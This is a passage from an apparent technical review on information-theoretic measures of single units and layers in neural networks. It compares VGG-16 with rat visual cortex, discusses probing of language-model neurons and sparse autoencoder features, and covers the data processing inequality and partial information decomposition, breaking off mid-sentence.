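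Four areas are too few for the shape alone to be convincing. If the four values came in random order, they would rise to a single peak in one of the two middle areas and then fall in 6 of the 24 possible orders. They would fall steadily, as luminance information does, in only 1. Noise could also contribute to the rise. Huang and colleagues note that noise pushes such estimates upward, and firing rates in the rat fell along the pathway, which may have made the averages less reliable. Noise wouldn't explain why the estimate then drops in LL, but that drop is much smaller than the one in the networks. Muratore and colleagues attribute this difference to the choice of areas, since the rat pathway continues beyond LL and the last layers of a network may correspond better to areas for memory and decisions.

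Luminosity information also falls during both phases. In VGG-16 it keeps falling after the dimension estimate has peaked, and in the rat it keeps falling from LI to LL. Its loss may help to explain why the dimension rises, but something else must explain why the dimension falls again. In VGG-16, information about contrast, orientation and corners increases during part of the rise, so pruning matches the rising dimension most closely for luminosity.

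Muratore and colleagues suggest that V1 to LL are very roughly comparable to layers 5 to 8, though they do not claim that each area corresponds to a particular layer. This range fits the decline in luminosity, contrast and orientation information. It also explains why the rat data do not show the early rise in contrast information, which would occur in the retina and thalamus, before V1. It fits the dimension curve less well. The peak found by Ansuini and colleagues lies roughly between the third and sixth convolutional layers, so the estimated dimension should already be near its peak or falling over much of layers 5 to 8, but in the rat it rises until the third of the four areas.

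The comparison works even less well for corners. After layer 5, corner information in VGG-16 falls and then levels off, but in both rats and monkeys, the share of neurons tuned to more than one orientation increases from V1 to higher areas. Muratore and colleagues call the two trends consistent, and in both, sensitivity to corners is better preserved than sensitivity to a single orientation. But the trends differ in direction over the supposedly matching layers.

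The evidence for orientation is better, because the same trend appears with simpler images. Fewer neurons are tuned to orientation in higher visual areas than in V1, and Matteucci and colleagues found a similar decline across VGG-16 when they showed it gratings. Muratore and colleagues cite another example of this tuning profile, *Motor-related signals support localization invariance for stable visual perception* (Benucci, 2022), which studied convolutional networks that receive movement signals along with the images. Because the decline appears with both photographs and gratings, correlated contrast is unlikely to explain it, but these results do not show how much of the decline is due to training.

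The results support a similar trend in VGG-16 and the rat visual system: information about luminance and contrast falls, while information about what the picture shows becomes easier to obtain from single units or neurons. This similarity could have different causes in each system. The comparison is indirect because the rats saw computer-generated objects, whereas the information profiles of VGG-16 come from photographs.

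In *Unraveling the complexity of rat object vision requires a full convolutional network* (2025), Muratore, Alemi and Zoccolan, two of them from the same team, compared VGG-16 with rats using the object images from three earlier studies of rat behaviour. When an object's appearance changed, the rats relied on the same parts of it more consistently than the network did. The researchers concluded that convolutional networks learn solutions that "only marginally match" those of biological vision.

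## Measuring units in residual networks, transformers and language models

Computing the luminosity, contrast and orientation profiles of VGG-16 requires knowing which patch of the photograph can affect each unit. The receptive-field formula gives that patch only for networks with a single path from input to output, and most later designs have many paths. In a residual network, a skip connection carries each block's input around the block and adds it to the block's output. A signal can therefore go through or around each block, so a network with ten blocks has 1,024 paths. If each block has two 3×3 convolutional layers, the longest path gives a unit after the last block a theoretical receptive field 41 pixels wide. But only that path reaches the outermost pixels, and a typical path goes through five blocks and covers a patch 21 pixels wide.

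Vision transformers cause a more serious problem. They cut the photograph into patches, often 16 pixels wide, and represent each patch by a list of activations called a token. An extra token, the class token, often supplies the input for the final classification. Attention layers update every token with a weighted sum over all the tokens, so after the first of these layers any unit can depend on the entire photograph. The weights also depend on the photograph, so the region that most affects a unit changes from image to image.

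A property of a patch is then no longer meaningful. Brightness over the theoretical receptive field would be the same for every unit in every layer, while the token's own 16-pixel patch may contribute very little to the activation.

Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, measured how far attention reaches across an image. An attention layer consists of several heads, each with its own weights. In the lowest layers, some heads drew mainly on nearby patches and others on the whole image, while in the highest layers all heads drew on the whole image. Large transformers trained only on ImageNet lacked the local heads even in the lowest layers, so the training data partly determines the region a unit depends on.

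### Replacing the patch

One replacement is to weight each pixel by its influence, as already suggested for VGG-16. Raghu and colleagues computed the gradient of the central activations with respect to every pixel and averaged its size over all channels and 32 photographs. In residual networks, the fields were local and grew gradually. In vision transformers, they changed from local to global about halfway through the network but kept a strong peak at the central patch. Skip connections cause this peak, which was much weaker in the output of the attention layers before the skip connection was added. Brightness weighted by influence is therefore a different variable before and after this addition, even at the same depth.

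Averaging over channels also hides differences between units at the same position, so a single-unit analysis needs a separate map for each unit. The map's weights should be averaged over many photographs and then fixed. Although attention varies between photographs, a separate map for each one would make the feature variable depend on the unit's own response. Suppose a unit detects wheels, which are usually dark, and its map covers the wheel when there is one and a broad area when there isn't. The unit would appear to carry information about the brightness of its field only because the field moves to a dark object whenever the unit is active.

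Properties of the whole image, such as its category or overall brightness, don't require a receptive field. They suit the class token, which can draw on the entire image from the first attention layer, but are less suitable for early units in a residual network, which cover only a small part of it.

Generated images offer a third solution, because the researcher sets the properties directly and knows their values without measuring any patch.

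### Faces with known shape and texture

Xu, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Deeper Interpretability of Deep Networks*, used a three-dimensional face generator that treats shape and texture separately. They generated about 26 million images by varying the age, emotion, viewpoint and lighting of 2,000 identities. A ten-layer residual network learned to name the identity in each image, with more than 99.9% accuracy on the test images.

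The researchers then chose two identities and added random noise to their shape or texture, making 10,000 variations of each kind at each of five viewpoints. Shape noise left accuracy at 100%, while texture noise lowered it by about 55%. Even when they made the shape noise five times larger than the variation that defines an identity, the network classified the resulting grotesque faces as the original identity at least 94% of the time.

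To find which parts of the face mattered, they measured the information between the output unit for that identity and each feature of the face, namely the position of each surface point and the colour of each texture pixel. They used the Gaussian-copula method, which suits this experiment fairly well because the noise followed a bell curve. For one identity, the informative points lay around the jaw line, mouth and forehead, and the informative pixels around the mouth. For the other, the informative features were the shape of the cheeks and the texture of the forehead. The same features were informative at all five viewpoints.

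These are measurements of single units, but the hidden-layer measurements are of principal components, which are weighted sums of all the layer's units. The researchers computed the components from the pooled activations just before the output layer and analysed the first six, which accounted for 26% to 30% of the variance. A component can carry a lot of information about the jaw line even if no single unit does, so its score can't be placed on a layer profile beside single-unit scores.

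The components carried information about many features that had little to do with the output. To separate these from the features that the decision uses, Xu and colleagues computed

$$\text{Red} = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y) - I(X;Y,Z)$$

where $X$ is a feature of the face, $Z$ a component of the hidden layer and $Y$ the output unit. The last term is the information that the component and the output give about the feature when both are known. If they tell us the same thing, knowing both adds nothing, and the redundancy is high. The table shows the result for on/off variables, each on half of the time.

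| Component | Output | $I(X;Z)$ | $I(X;Y)$ | $I(X;Y,Z)$ | Redundancy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| matches the feature | matches the feature | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| matches the feature | unrelated to the feature | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| unrelated to the feature | matches the feature | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| unrelated to the feature | on if exactly one of feature and component is on | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

In the second row, the layer represents the feature but the decision doesn't use it. The last row shows that the measure can be negative, so a value near zero can also occur when a combined effect cancels out shared information.

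Sharing information with the output doesn't generally prove that the network uses a unit. If two units in an early layer are exact copies and later layers take input from only one of them, both have the same redundancy with the output. The measure is more convincing in the layer that Xu and colleagues chose. Rearranging the formula gives $I(Y;Z) - I(Y;Z|X)$, which can be positive only if the component and the output are related. The output unit is a weighted sum of the pooled activations, and principal components are uncorrelated, so the output can correlate with a component only if that component has some weight in the sum. This argument is only approximate, because the researchers computed the components for all viewpoints together but the information for each viewpoint separately.

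Only a few components had clear redundancy with the decision. These were mainly the second shape component and first texture component for the first identity, and the second shape component and third texture component for the second. The study covers two identities and one hidden layer, so it doesn't show where in the network the unused features disappear.

### Grammatical labels and language models

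A language model takes as input text divided into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each unit has one activation per token. The feature variable can be a label for the word in its sentence, such as its tense, so there is no patch to define.

Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, asked how many units are needed to identify such labels in 36 languages. They compared the final layer of a multilingual version of BERT, a transformer that represents each word by 768 numbers, with fastText, an older method that gives each word the same numbers in every sentence. Their probe, a model that predicts the label from the activations, fits a multivariate bell curve to the activations of the words with each label. The curve for any subset of units can be derived from the curve for all of them, so one training run is enough. Choosing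 50 of the 768 units by retraining a probe for every candidate would take about 38,000 runs for each grammatical property.

The probe also gives an information estimate. If $q(x_n|y_n)$ is the probability it assigns to the correct label of word $n$, given the activations of the chosen units, then

$$I(X;Y) \geq H(X) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log_2 q(x_n|y_n)$$

apart from sampling error, where the $N$ words are ones that the researchers kept out of training. Unlike the plug-in estimate, this one tends to be too low. Suppose past and present tense are equally common and the probe always favours the correct one, but with a probability of only 0.8. The units determine the tense completely, so the true information is 1 bit, but the estimate is 0.68.

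Torroba Hennigen and colleagues divided the estimated information by the entropy of the label, as Muratore and colleagues did for images. The best two units of fastText averaged 0.306 on this normalised measure, about twice as much as the best two of BERT. With 50 units, the gap between the models shrank to 0.053. Adding units beyond about 10 in fastText and about 35 in BERT gained little. For Latin, the probe's accuracy of slightly more than 65% was misleading, because always guessing the most common label would have done equally well. The normalised information was close to zero.

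The method's reliance on bell curves is a weakness, because many activations don't follow them and the estimates sometimes fell as the researchers added units. Researchers usually judge a ranking of units by how well a probe does with the highest-ranked ones, but Antverg and Belinkov (2021) found in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* that a strong probe can make up for a bad ranking. They tested the method on 156 combinations of language, property and layer. In some cases, the bell-curve probe did better with randomly chosen units than a linear probe did with the units it ranked highest.

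Part of the bell-curve probe's success came from memorising words. Antverg and Belinkov checked this by giving every distinct word a random label and testing whether the probe could learn those labels. The same problem can affect a single-unit score, since a unit that responds only to "was" carries information about tense. Assigning one random label to each word would reveal the problem, but shuffling the labels of individual tokens would not, because "was" would then have different labels in different places.

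They also warn that the units with the most information about a property are not necessarily the ones the model uses for it. The units ranked highest by the difference between their average activations for each label were less useful to the probes, but changing them usually affected the model's output more.

### Which numbers count as units

Both studies used activations from the output of a layer, after the skip connection. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, argue that there is little reason to expect individual numbers in this output to be meaningful. In a transformer, the output is a running sum that every layer reads from and adds to through weighted sums. If we ignore the normalisation between layers, we could therefore replace two numbers $a$ and $b$ with $a+b$ and $a-b$, and adjust the surrounding weights to match, without changing what the network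 computes. For two independent yes/no properties, this would halve the best single-unit scores, as in the earlier comparison of disentanglement measures.

A nonlinear function acts separately on each unit inside the fully connected parts of a transformer, so mixing these units would change the computation. Gurnee and colleagues used only these units. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues could largely separate English tenses with two numbers from BERT's running sum, which suggests that training sometimes aligns properties with single numbers there too, but a layer profile is better justified for the inner units.

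Gurnee and colleagues examined how seven language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, represent more than 100 properties, from parts of speech to programming languages. They list mutual information with the label among the established ways to rank units, but they mostly trained linear classifiers that used only a few units. In the middle layers, they found units that were active almost only in French text or in code written in Go. In the early layers, many units distinguished a phrase such as "social security" from similar word pairs almost perfectly, but in a larger body of text the same units also responded to many unrelated phrases. Adding the activations of three such units nearly isolated "social security".

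The choice of text therefore matters as much as the choice of photographs. Suppose a unit responds to every occurrence of a phrase and to one in 1,000 other tokens. With equal numbers of positive and negative examples, its normalised information is 0.99. In ordinary text, if the phrase makes up one in 100,000 tokens, its normalised information is still 0.55, although 99% of the unit's responses are to other tokens.

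A single-unit score can also fall because units become more specialised. Gurnee and colleagues found separate units for different sports that responded to the names of athletes. If half the people in a dataset were athletes, one unit that responded to all athletes and nobody else would carry 1 bit about whether a person is an athlete. If four units each responded only to athletes from a different one of four equally common sports, each would carry only 0.14 bits, although together they would identify every athlete. A decline from one layer to the next, or from a small model to a large one, may therefore mean that the network draws finer distinctions.

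### Learned sparse features

If single activations mix several properties, a researcher can use a sparse autoencoder to look for units that are more specific. The autoencoder learns to convert a layer's activations into a longer list of numbers, most of them zero for any given input, from which it can approximately reconstruct the activations. Each entry in the list is called a sparse feature and has one value per input, so any measure for single units also applies to it. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) examined the images that most strongly activate units in CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. The network's own units responded to several unrelated things, whereas some sparse features responded to one attribute, such as blond hair.

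Studies of vision transformers often describe these features by their label entropy. Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, add up a feature's activations for the images of each category $c$ and divide by the total to get a share $p_c$. The label entropy is $-\sum_c p_c \log p_c$. It is zero if the feature responds to only one category and highest if it responds equally to all. Label entropy differs greatly from mutual information, as the next table shows for on/off features and 50,000 photographs in 1,000 equally common categories.

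| The sparse feature is on for | Label entropy (bits) | Mutual information with category (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| every image of one category | 0 | 0.011 |
| a single photograph | 0 | 0.0002 |
| every image of 500 categories | 8.97 | 1.00 |
| 4% of the images of every category | 9.97 | 0 |

Label entropy identifies the perfect detector in the first row, which has a very low mutual information score. But label entropy doesn't depend on how often a feature is on, so it can't distinguish that detector from a feature that responds to only one photograph. Lim and colleagues also computed it only from the images that activate each feature most strongly, which excludes weaker responses to other categories.

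In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) plotted label entropy for all 12 layers of a small vision transformer. They trained an autoencoder with 960 features on the class token of each layer, at many stages of training. Label entropy was high in the deeper layers with the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, but high in the early layers with an image set of ten broad categories.

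The trained network classified 72.55% of images correctly from its final layer, so the ImageNet result can't mean that deep layers lack information about category. Järve and colleagues suggest that 960 features are too few to give each of 1,000 categories its own. With ten categories, there are 96 features for each. If they are right, the profile partly reflects the size of the autoencoder. Repeating the ImageNet measurement with a much larger autoencoder would test this. In the sample that the researchers classified, features for single categories did become more common during training, rising from 70 of 825 active features after the first epoch to 461 of 1,406 at the end.

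Sparse features would also get low average scores for properties such as brightness. In this study, about 32 of the 960 features were on for each image, so a typical feature was off 97% of the time. Even if its nonzero activations were spread evenly over 19 of the 20 bins, with the zeros in the remaining bin, the entropy would be about 0.35 bits. Its normalised information about 20 equally common brightness levels would then be at most about 0.08.

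Other evidence about depth is more descriptive. Lim and colleagues trained autoencoders on four layers of CLIP. For a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge, the strongest features in layers 5 and 8 responded to its triangular shape, and those in layer 11 responded to the bridge itself. *VisualScratchpad* (2026) reports that features in a larger version of CLIP progress from colours and textures to objects and then scenes.

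Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain*, matched sparse features from every layer to brain scans of people viewing the same photographs. CLIP's later layers matched brain areas for simple visual properties as well as areas for objects and scenes. This differs from the steady loss of luminosity information in VGG-16. However, the study measured cosine similarity to brain activity, and a feature can resemble activity in an early visual area without carrying information about brightness.

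Sparse features also have the receptive field problem. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, describe a feature for despair that was most active on a patch of bare floor, although the evidence for it was a pile of spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. Among the 100 features they reviewed in each layer of a CLIP model, such mismatches were rare before layer 9 but affected about 14% in layer 22. To find the evidence, they traced each activation back to the input patches. They then added patches to a blank image in order of estimated importance and recorded how quickly the activation returned. A tracing method designed for attention did better than plain gradients, so gradient-based receptive fields may be inaccurate in transformers.

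Ro, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, offer a way to decide which features to compare with properties of a single patch. They take two crops of a photograph, one patch apart, and compare a feature's activations on the patches the crops share. A feature depends on local evidence if its activations stay on the same content, and on the wider context if they move elsewhere. In the final layer of three CLIP models, most features had low scores for movement, but separate groups had high scores. The brightness or orientation of a patch could be a sensible variable for the stable features, while the others need a property of the whole image.

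Sparse features also need a control equivalent to the random network. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared a fully trained autoencoder for a language model with one whose decoder, the part that reconstructs the activations, stayed frozen during training. The frozen version explained only 43% of the variance in the activations, compared with 85% for the trained one. Yet when a classifier could use only the best feature for each concept, the frozen version scored 0.669 and the trained one 0.721. Much of a high single-feature score can therefore come from choosing the best of very many candidates.

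## Whether information lost from single units is lost from the layer

The luminosity, contrast and orientation profiles of VGG-16 fall in the deep layers, but they describe units one at a time. A layer can still contain information that its units don't carry individually, and the average can fall for reasons other than a loss of information.

### The data processing inequality

Let $X$ be a property of the image, and let $A$ and $B$ be all the activations of an earlier and a later layer. In a plain chain of layers, the network computes $B$ from $A$ alone. Someone who knows $A$ therefore learns nothing more about $X$ from $B$, so $I(X;B|A) = 0$. The information in both layers together is

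$$I(X;A,B) = I(X;A) + I(X;B|A) = I(X;B) + I(X;A|B)$$

Removing the term that equals zero gives

$$I(X;B) = I(X;A) - I(X;A|B) \leq I(X;A)$$

This is the data processing inequality. The subtracted term, $I(X;A|B)$, is exactly the information about the property that is lost between the earlier layer and the later one. The inequality applies to every property, including category, so the last layer of a network that recognises dogs has no more information about whether a photograph shows a dog than the photograph itself has.

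In a residual network, each block's output depends only on the previous block's output, so the inequality holds from block to block. But a layer inside a block can have less information than the block's output, because the skip connection also carries the block's input to its output.

A single unit in $B$ can carry no more information than $A$ as a whole, but it can carry more than any one unit in $A$, so the average information per unit can still rise from $A$ to $B$.

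### Two uninformative units that determine a property

Suppose that each half of a picture is bright or dark, independently and with equal probability. Unit $a$ is on if the left half is bright, and unit $b$ is on if the right half is bright. The property is whether the picture has an edge in the middle, which it does when exactly one half is bright. Half of the pictures have an edge whether $a$ is on or off, so $a$ alone carries 0 bits about the property, and so does $b$, but together they determine it and carry 1 bit. This function is called exclusive or, and Williams and Beer (2010) use it in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* to illustrate information that only a combination of variables provides.

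A network with rectifiers can compute the edge in two steps. One unit in the second layer computes $\max(a-b,0)$ and is on only if the left half alone is bright. Another computes $\max(b-a,0)$ and is on only if the right half alone is bright. A unit in the third layer adds their outputs. The table shows the information in bits.

| Layer | Edge, average unit | Edge, whole layer | Left half's brightness, average unit | Left half's brightness, whole layer | Entire picture, whole layer |
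|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The information in the whole layer never rises from one layer to the next, as the inequality requires. The single-unit average for the edge rises from 0 to 1 bit even though every layer determines the edge completely. For the left half's brightness, the single-unit average falls and the layer loses the information too. The averages alone wouldn't show this difference.

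### One property spread over 250 units

The average can also fall without any loss. Take a layer of 250 units with independent activations that all follow the same bell curve. The first unit's activation equals some property $X$, and the others have nothing to do with it. Now rotate the activations, so that each of 250 new units is a weighted sum of the old ones and $X$ has the same weight, $1/\sqrt{250}$, in all of them. Each new unit has a correlation of 0.063 with $X$ and carries

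$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{250}\right) \approx 0.003 \text{ bits}$$

Yet the layer still determines $X$ exactly, because adding up all 250 activations and dividing by $\sqrt{250}$ gives $X$. The new units are independent of each other, so any $k$ of them together carry $-\frac{1}{2}\log_2(1 - k/250)$ bits:

| Units read together | Information about the property (bits) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 |
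| 100 | 0.37 |
| 225 | 1.66 |
| 249 | 3.98 |
| 250 | no limit |

With 20 equally filled bins, the original units carry an average of 4.32/250, or about 0.017 bits, of information about $X$, and the rotation lowers this average to about 0.003 bits. With 1,500 images, an error of about 0.01 bits can remain after the first-order correction for sampling bias, so the rotated layer would appear to have lost the property completely. A classifier that reads only a sample of units can also miss most of the information, since 100 of the rotated units together carry only 0.37 bits. But a unit in the next layer can recover $X$ exactly by weighting all 250 activations equally.

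Removing duplicates has a similar effect on the average. If 250 on/off units are identical and each carries 1 bit about brightness, the average is 1 bit. If training turns 200 of them into detectors of properties unrelated to brightness, the average falls to 0.2 bits, but the layer still carries 1 bit. This could easily happen in a trained network, because many filters in an early layer may respond to similar things.

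### Networks fitted to people's choices and response times

Jaffe and colleagues observed that single units lost information without a matching fall in what a classifier could read from the layer. They used data from 75 players of an online game, Lost in Migration. A central bird, the target, points left, right, up or down, and the player presses the matching arrow key. The surrounding birds, called flankers, all point in one direction, which may differ from the target's. People respond more slowly and less accurately when it does, which psychologists call the congruency effect. The birds also vary in layout and position on the screen.

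The researchers trained a separate network for each player, with six convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. The network's four outputs set the average rates at which evidence for the four directions builds up in a standard model of decision-making. The first direction to reach a threshold becomes the response, and the time this takes, plus a constant, is the response time. They fitted the network and the decision model together to the choices and response times from 16,250 trials, so the networks learned to reproduce the players' mistakes too. On 5,000 new trials, the networks' accuracy, response times and congruency effects all correlated with the players' at 0.77 or higher.

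They defined a convolutional unit's activation as the largest value on its feature map after the rectifier. They sorted these activations into ten bins and divided each unit's information about a property by the property's entropy. They also trained linear classifiers on all the active units of each layer. Both analyses used only trials in which the flankers pointed in a different direction from the target, because flankers pointing the same way would give away the answer.

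| Property | Average single-unit information | Accuracy of a linear classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Target direction | rises to layer 4, falls to layer 6, rises sharply in layer 7 | 27% in layer 1, at least 97% in layer 4, high afterwards |
| Flanker direction | rises, then falls | rises, then falls less, and stays relatively high |
| Layout | rises, then falls | rises, then falls |
| Horizontal and vertical position | rises, then falls | rises until layer 6, drops slightly in layer 7 |

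Layer 1 as a whole must carry information about the direction, even though the classifier's 27% accuracy there is close to the 25% expected by chance. If a classifier identifies one of four equally common directions from layer 4 with 97% accuracy, that layer's activations carry at least 1.76 of the 2 bits, by Fano's inequality. The network computes layer 4 from the earlier layers, so layer 1 also carries at least 1.76 bits. The classifier fails on layer 1 because it is linear and because taking the largest value of each feature map removes the location of the response, which makes it hard to separate the target from the flankers.

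Between layers 4 and 6, the share of units that responded more strongly to just one target direction fell. More units responded more weakly to just one direction or had no simple preference. The researchers interpret this as a change from specialised units to a code spread over many units.

They also measured how many dimensions the activations occupied, using the participation ratio,

$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

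where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th principal component, after subtracting the average activations for each target direction. The ratio is 1 if all the variance lies along one component, and equals the number of components if they all have the same variance. It rose sharply in layers 5 and 6. A rotation like the one above would leave it unchanged, so these layers did more than redistribute the same signals.

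Differences between the layers may also have contributed to the fall in single-unit information. Layer 6 has 256 filters, twice as many as layer 4, and the researchers excluded a different share of silent units in each layer. A comparison with a second set of networks avoids much of this problem. The researchers trained another 75 networks with the same architecture and images to give the target's true direction instead of the player's response. In layers 5 and 6, units in these networks carried substantially more information about both target and flanker direction than units in the fitted networks, but classifiers did about equally well on both sets. So two layers of the same size can differ widely in average single-unit information even when a linear classifier can get very similar information from each.

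### Interference from the flankers

If networks filter out the flankers by discarding information about them, networks that retain more of it should have larger congruency effects. Jaffe and colleagues tested this across the 75 fitted networks with two measures, single-unit information and classifier accuracy for flanker direction. Single-unit information in layer 3 correlated with the congruency effect on accuracy, but neither measure otherwise predicted the effect on accuracy or response time in any layer. One positive result among 28 combinations of measure, effect and layer is weak evidence for the prediction.

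The angle between the target and flanker signals did predict the effect on accuracy. A linear classifier for four directions has four weight vectors in the space of activations, one per direction. The target vectors span one subspace and the flanker vectors span another. The subspace alignment is the average cosine of the principal angles between these subspaces, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular.

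In the simplest case, the target signal $t$ and the flanker signal $f$ each lie along one direction, with an angle $\theta$ between them. A later unit that reads along the target direction receives

$$t + f\cos\theta$$

Half of the flanker signal gets through if the cosine of the angle is 0.5, and none does if it is 0, however much flanker information the layer has. Rotating all the activations together would change the single-unit information but not the angle, so it makes sense that the angle is the better predictor.

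Alignment was high in layer 3 and then fell. From layer 4 onward, networks with higher alignment had larger congruency effects on accuracy. The networks trained on the true direction had lower alignment from layer 3 onward and no congruency effect on accuracy. However, alignment didn't predict the effect on response time in any layer, and the researchers didn't change the alignment to see whether the errors changed with it.

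Recordings from monkeys fit the idea that encoding properties along separate directions prevents them from interfering with each other. *Orthogonal neural representations support perceptual judgments of natural stimuli* found that groups of neurons in area V4 encode an object's position along directions perpendicular to those that encode background features.

### Object position, size and pose along the visual pathway

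Irrelevant information may even be easier to read when it is kept apart from the rest. In 2016, Hong, Yamins and colleagues compared recordings from V4 and from the inferior temporal cortex, a later area, in macaques. They used 5,760 images of 64 objects on randomly chosen backgrounds, and varied the objects' position, size and pose independently. Linear readouts of these properties were more accurate in the inferior temporal cortex than in V4, although none of the properties helps identify an object's category.

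The same trend appeared in a network trained only to categorise images. Its top hidden layer gave the most accurate readout for every property tested. By the data processing inequality, this layer can't have had more information about position than the first layer, so the readout of position must have improved because the information was in a more accessible form. In the brain, the inequality doesn't apply strictly to two neighbouring areas, because signals can bypass an area or return to it.

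These results are compatible with the fall in luminosity information in VGG-16. An object's position against a varied background is hard to compute from pixels, whereas a patch's brightness is the average of its pixels. A network that separates objects from backgrounds may make position easier to read and brightness harder. But the results are evidence against a general rule that networks discard whatever the task doesn't require.

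*Factorized visual representations in the primate visual system and deep neural networks* reports that, from V4 to the inferior temporal cortex, responses to an object's identity became less dependent on its position, and variation in identity and position lay along more separate directions. A group of neurons can therefore become more tolerant of changes in position without losing information about position.

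### Reconstructing a layer's input

*Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* measured losses at each layer without choosing an image property. The study covered nine convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, including VGG-16. For every convolutional layer, the researchers took one patch of the layer's input per photograph, just large enough for the filters to cover at one position. They then trained a linear decoder to reconstruct the patch from the layer's output at that position. They used 40,000 photographs for training and 8,000 for testing, and defined recoverability as

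$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared error}}{\text{variance of the patches}}$$

Across layers with filters larger than 1×1, recoverability fell from close to 1.0 to between 0.1 and 0.4 in VGG-16 and six of the other networks. It fell less in MobileNetV2, from 0.99 to 0.66. In EfficientNet-B0, it rose again at the end, from 0.49 to 0.79.

A layer can have low values without losing most of its input as a whole. In the deepest layers of VGG-16, a patch consists of 3×3 positions in 512 feature maps, or 4,608 numbers, and the output at one position has only 512. But each input position, except at the borders, belongs to nine overlapping patches, so it affects the output at nine positions. The layer as a whole has as many outputs as inputs, and the number falls only at the next pooling layer. A decoder that also used the outputs at neighbouring positions might recover much more of the patch.

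In networks with varied layer types, a layer's compression of its input predicted recoverability better than its depth did. The measure of compression was the number of principal components that account for 98% of the variance in the input patches, divided by the number of output channels. Four ResNet-50 layers of the same shape had ratios of 6.9, 3.5, 6.8 and 7.6, and their recoverability was 0.52, 0.85, 0.52 and 0.38, respectively.

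To isolate the effect of training, the researchers replaced a layer's weights with random ones and gave it the same inputs. Patches were usually slightly harder to recover with the trained weights than with the random ones. Averaged over layers, the difference in recovery (trained minus random) was negative in 10 of 13 trained networks and ranged from −0.103 in AlexNet to +0.039 in a ResNet-18 trained on small photographs. In VGG-16 it was −0.029. The particular filters that training produces therefore add little to the loss, most of which also occurs with random filters.

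High recoverability doesn't prove that a layer has preserved the photograph either. The last convolutional layer had a recoverability of 0.98 in a VGG-16 trained to distinguish 10 categories and 0.75 in a VGG-16 trained to distinguish 100. The average difference between the two networks was almost the same when individual layers had random weights, so it came from the layers' inputs. In the 10-category network, the inputs to the last layer may have been easier to reconstruct because earlier layers had already reduced them to a few directions.

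### Information that a restricted decoder can use

Recoverability depends on the decoder. Where a layer compresses its input, decoders with an additional nonlinear part recovered more than the linear one, so the published values are lower bounds. The researchers therefore relate the measure to usable information, a concept from 2020 that replaces the ideal observer of Shannon's theory with a limited family of predictors, $\mathcal{V}$:

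$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \to X) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(X) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(X|Y)$$

Here $H_{\mathcal{V}}(X|Y)$ is the lowest average of $-\log_2 q(x|y)$ that any predictor in the family can reach, where $q(x|y)$ is the probability the predictor assigns to the correct value. $H_{\mathcal{V}}(X)$ is the corresponding value for predictors that don't see $Y$. If the family includes every possible predictor, the difference between the two is the ordinary mutual information.

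Usable information can increase from one layer to the next, so it doesn't obey the data processing inequality. In the picture with two halves, a linear classifier gets 0 bits about the edge from layer 1 and 1 bit from each of layers 2 and 3, although all three layers carry 1 bit of Shannon information about it. The rises in classifier accuracy in the cartoon-bird networks and along the macaque pathway are gains in usable information.

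Even a perfect ranking by recoverability could differ from one by mutual information. Suppose a layer's input varies along ten independent directions, with a variance of 100 along one and 1 along each of the other nine. Encoder P passes on only the high-variance direction, encoder Q passes on only the other nine, and both add noise of variance 0.01. All the values are normally distributed.

| Encoder | Recoverability | Mutual information with the input (bits) |
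|---|---|---|
| P | 0.92 | 6.6 |
| Q | 0.08 | 30.0 |

Recoverability weights each direction in proportion to its variance, while mutual information counts every direction that stands out from the noise. The study found the same kind of reversal in a model based on ResNet-18. In all three layers tested after the first, the trained filters carried less mutual information than random ones, for example 206 bits compared with 261. But in two of these layers, the trained filters gave higher recoverability when the noise was low. Training may therefore favour the strongest patterns in the input over many weak ones.

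Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantification and Analysis of Layer-wise and Pixel-wise Information Discarding*, measure both how much a layer uses each pixel and how well the pixel can be reconstructed from the layer. To measure use, they find how much random noise can be added to each pixel while the layer's activations stay nearly the same. If a lot of noise can be added, the pixel contributes little to the activations. To measure reconstruction, they reconstruct the image from the layer and calculate the uncertainty of each pixel. A pixel in a clear blue sky may be discarded by the first measure, because it has almost no effect on the layer, but preserved by the second, because its neighbours make it easy to reconstruct.

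### Redundancy and synergy

The examples of the edge and of the duplicate units are opposite extremes of how units can share information. Williams and Beer introduced partial information decomposition to describe the cases in between. They divide the information that units $A$ and $B$ provide about a property $X$ into redundancy $R$, which either unit provides; unique information $U_A$ and $U_B$, which only one of them provides; and synergy $S$, which requires both. Then

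$$I(X;A) = R + U_A, \qquad I(X;B) = R + U_B$$

$$I(X;A,B) = R + U_A + U_B + S$$

These are three equations with four unknowns. Subtracting the first two from the third gives $S - R$, so mutual information alone can show whether $S$ or $R$ is larger, but not how large either is. This is why the redundancy measure that Xu and colleagues applied to faces, $R - S$, can be negative or cancel out to zero.

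Williams and Beer therefore add a definition of redundancy. For each value of the property, they take the smaller of the two units' specific information, using the same quantity as in the table of handwritten letters, and average the results over all values. For the edge, this gives:

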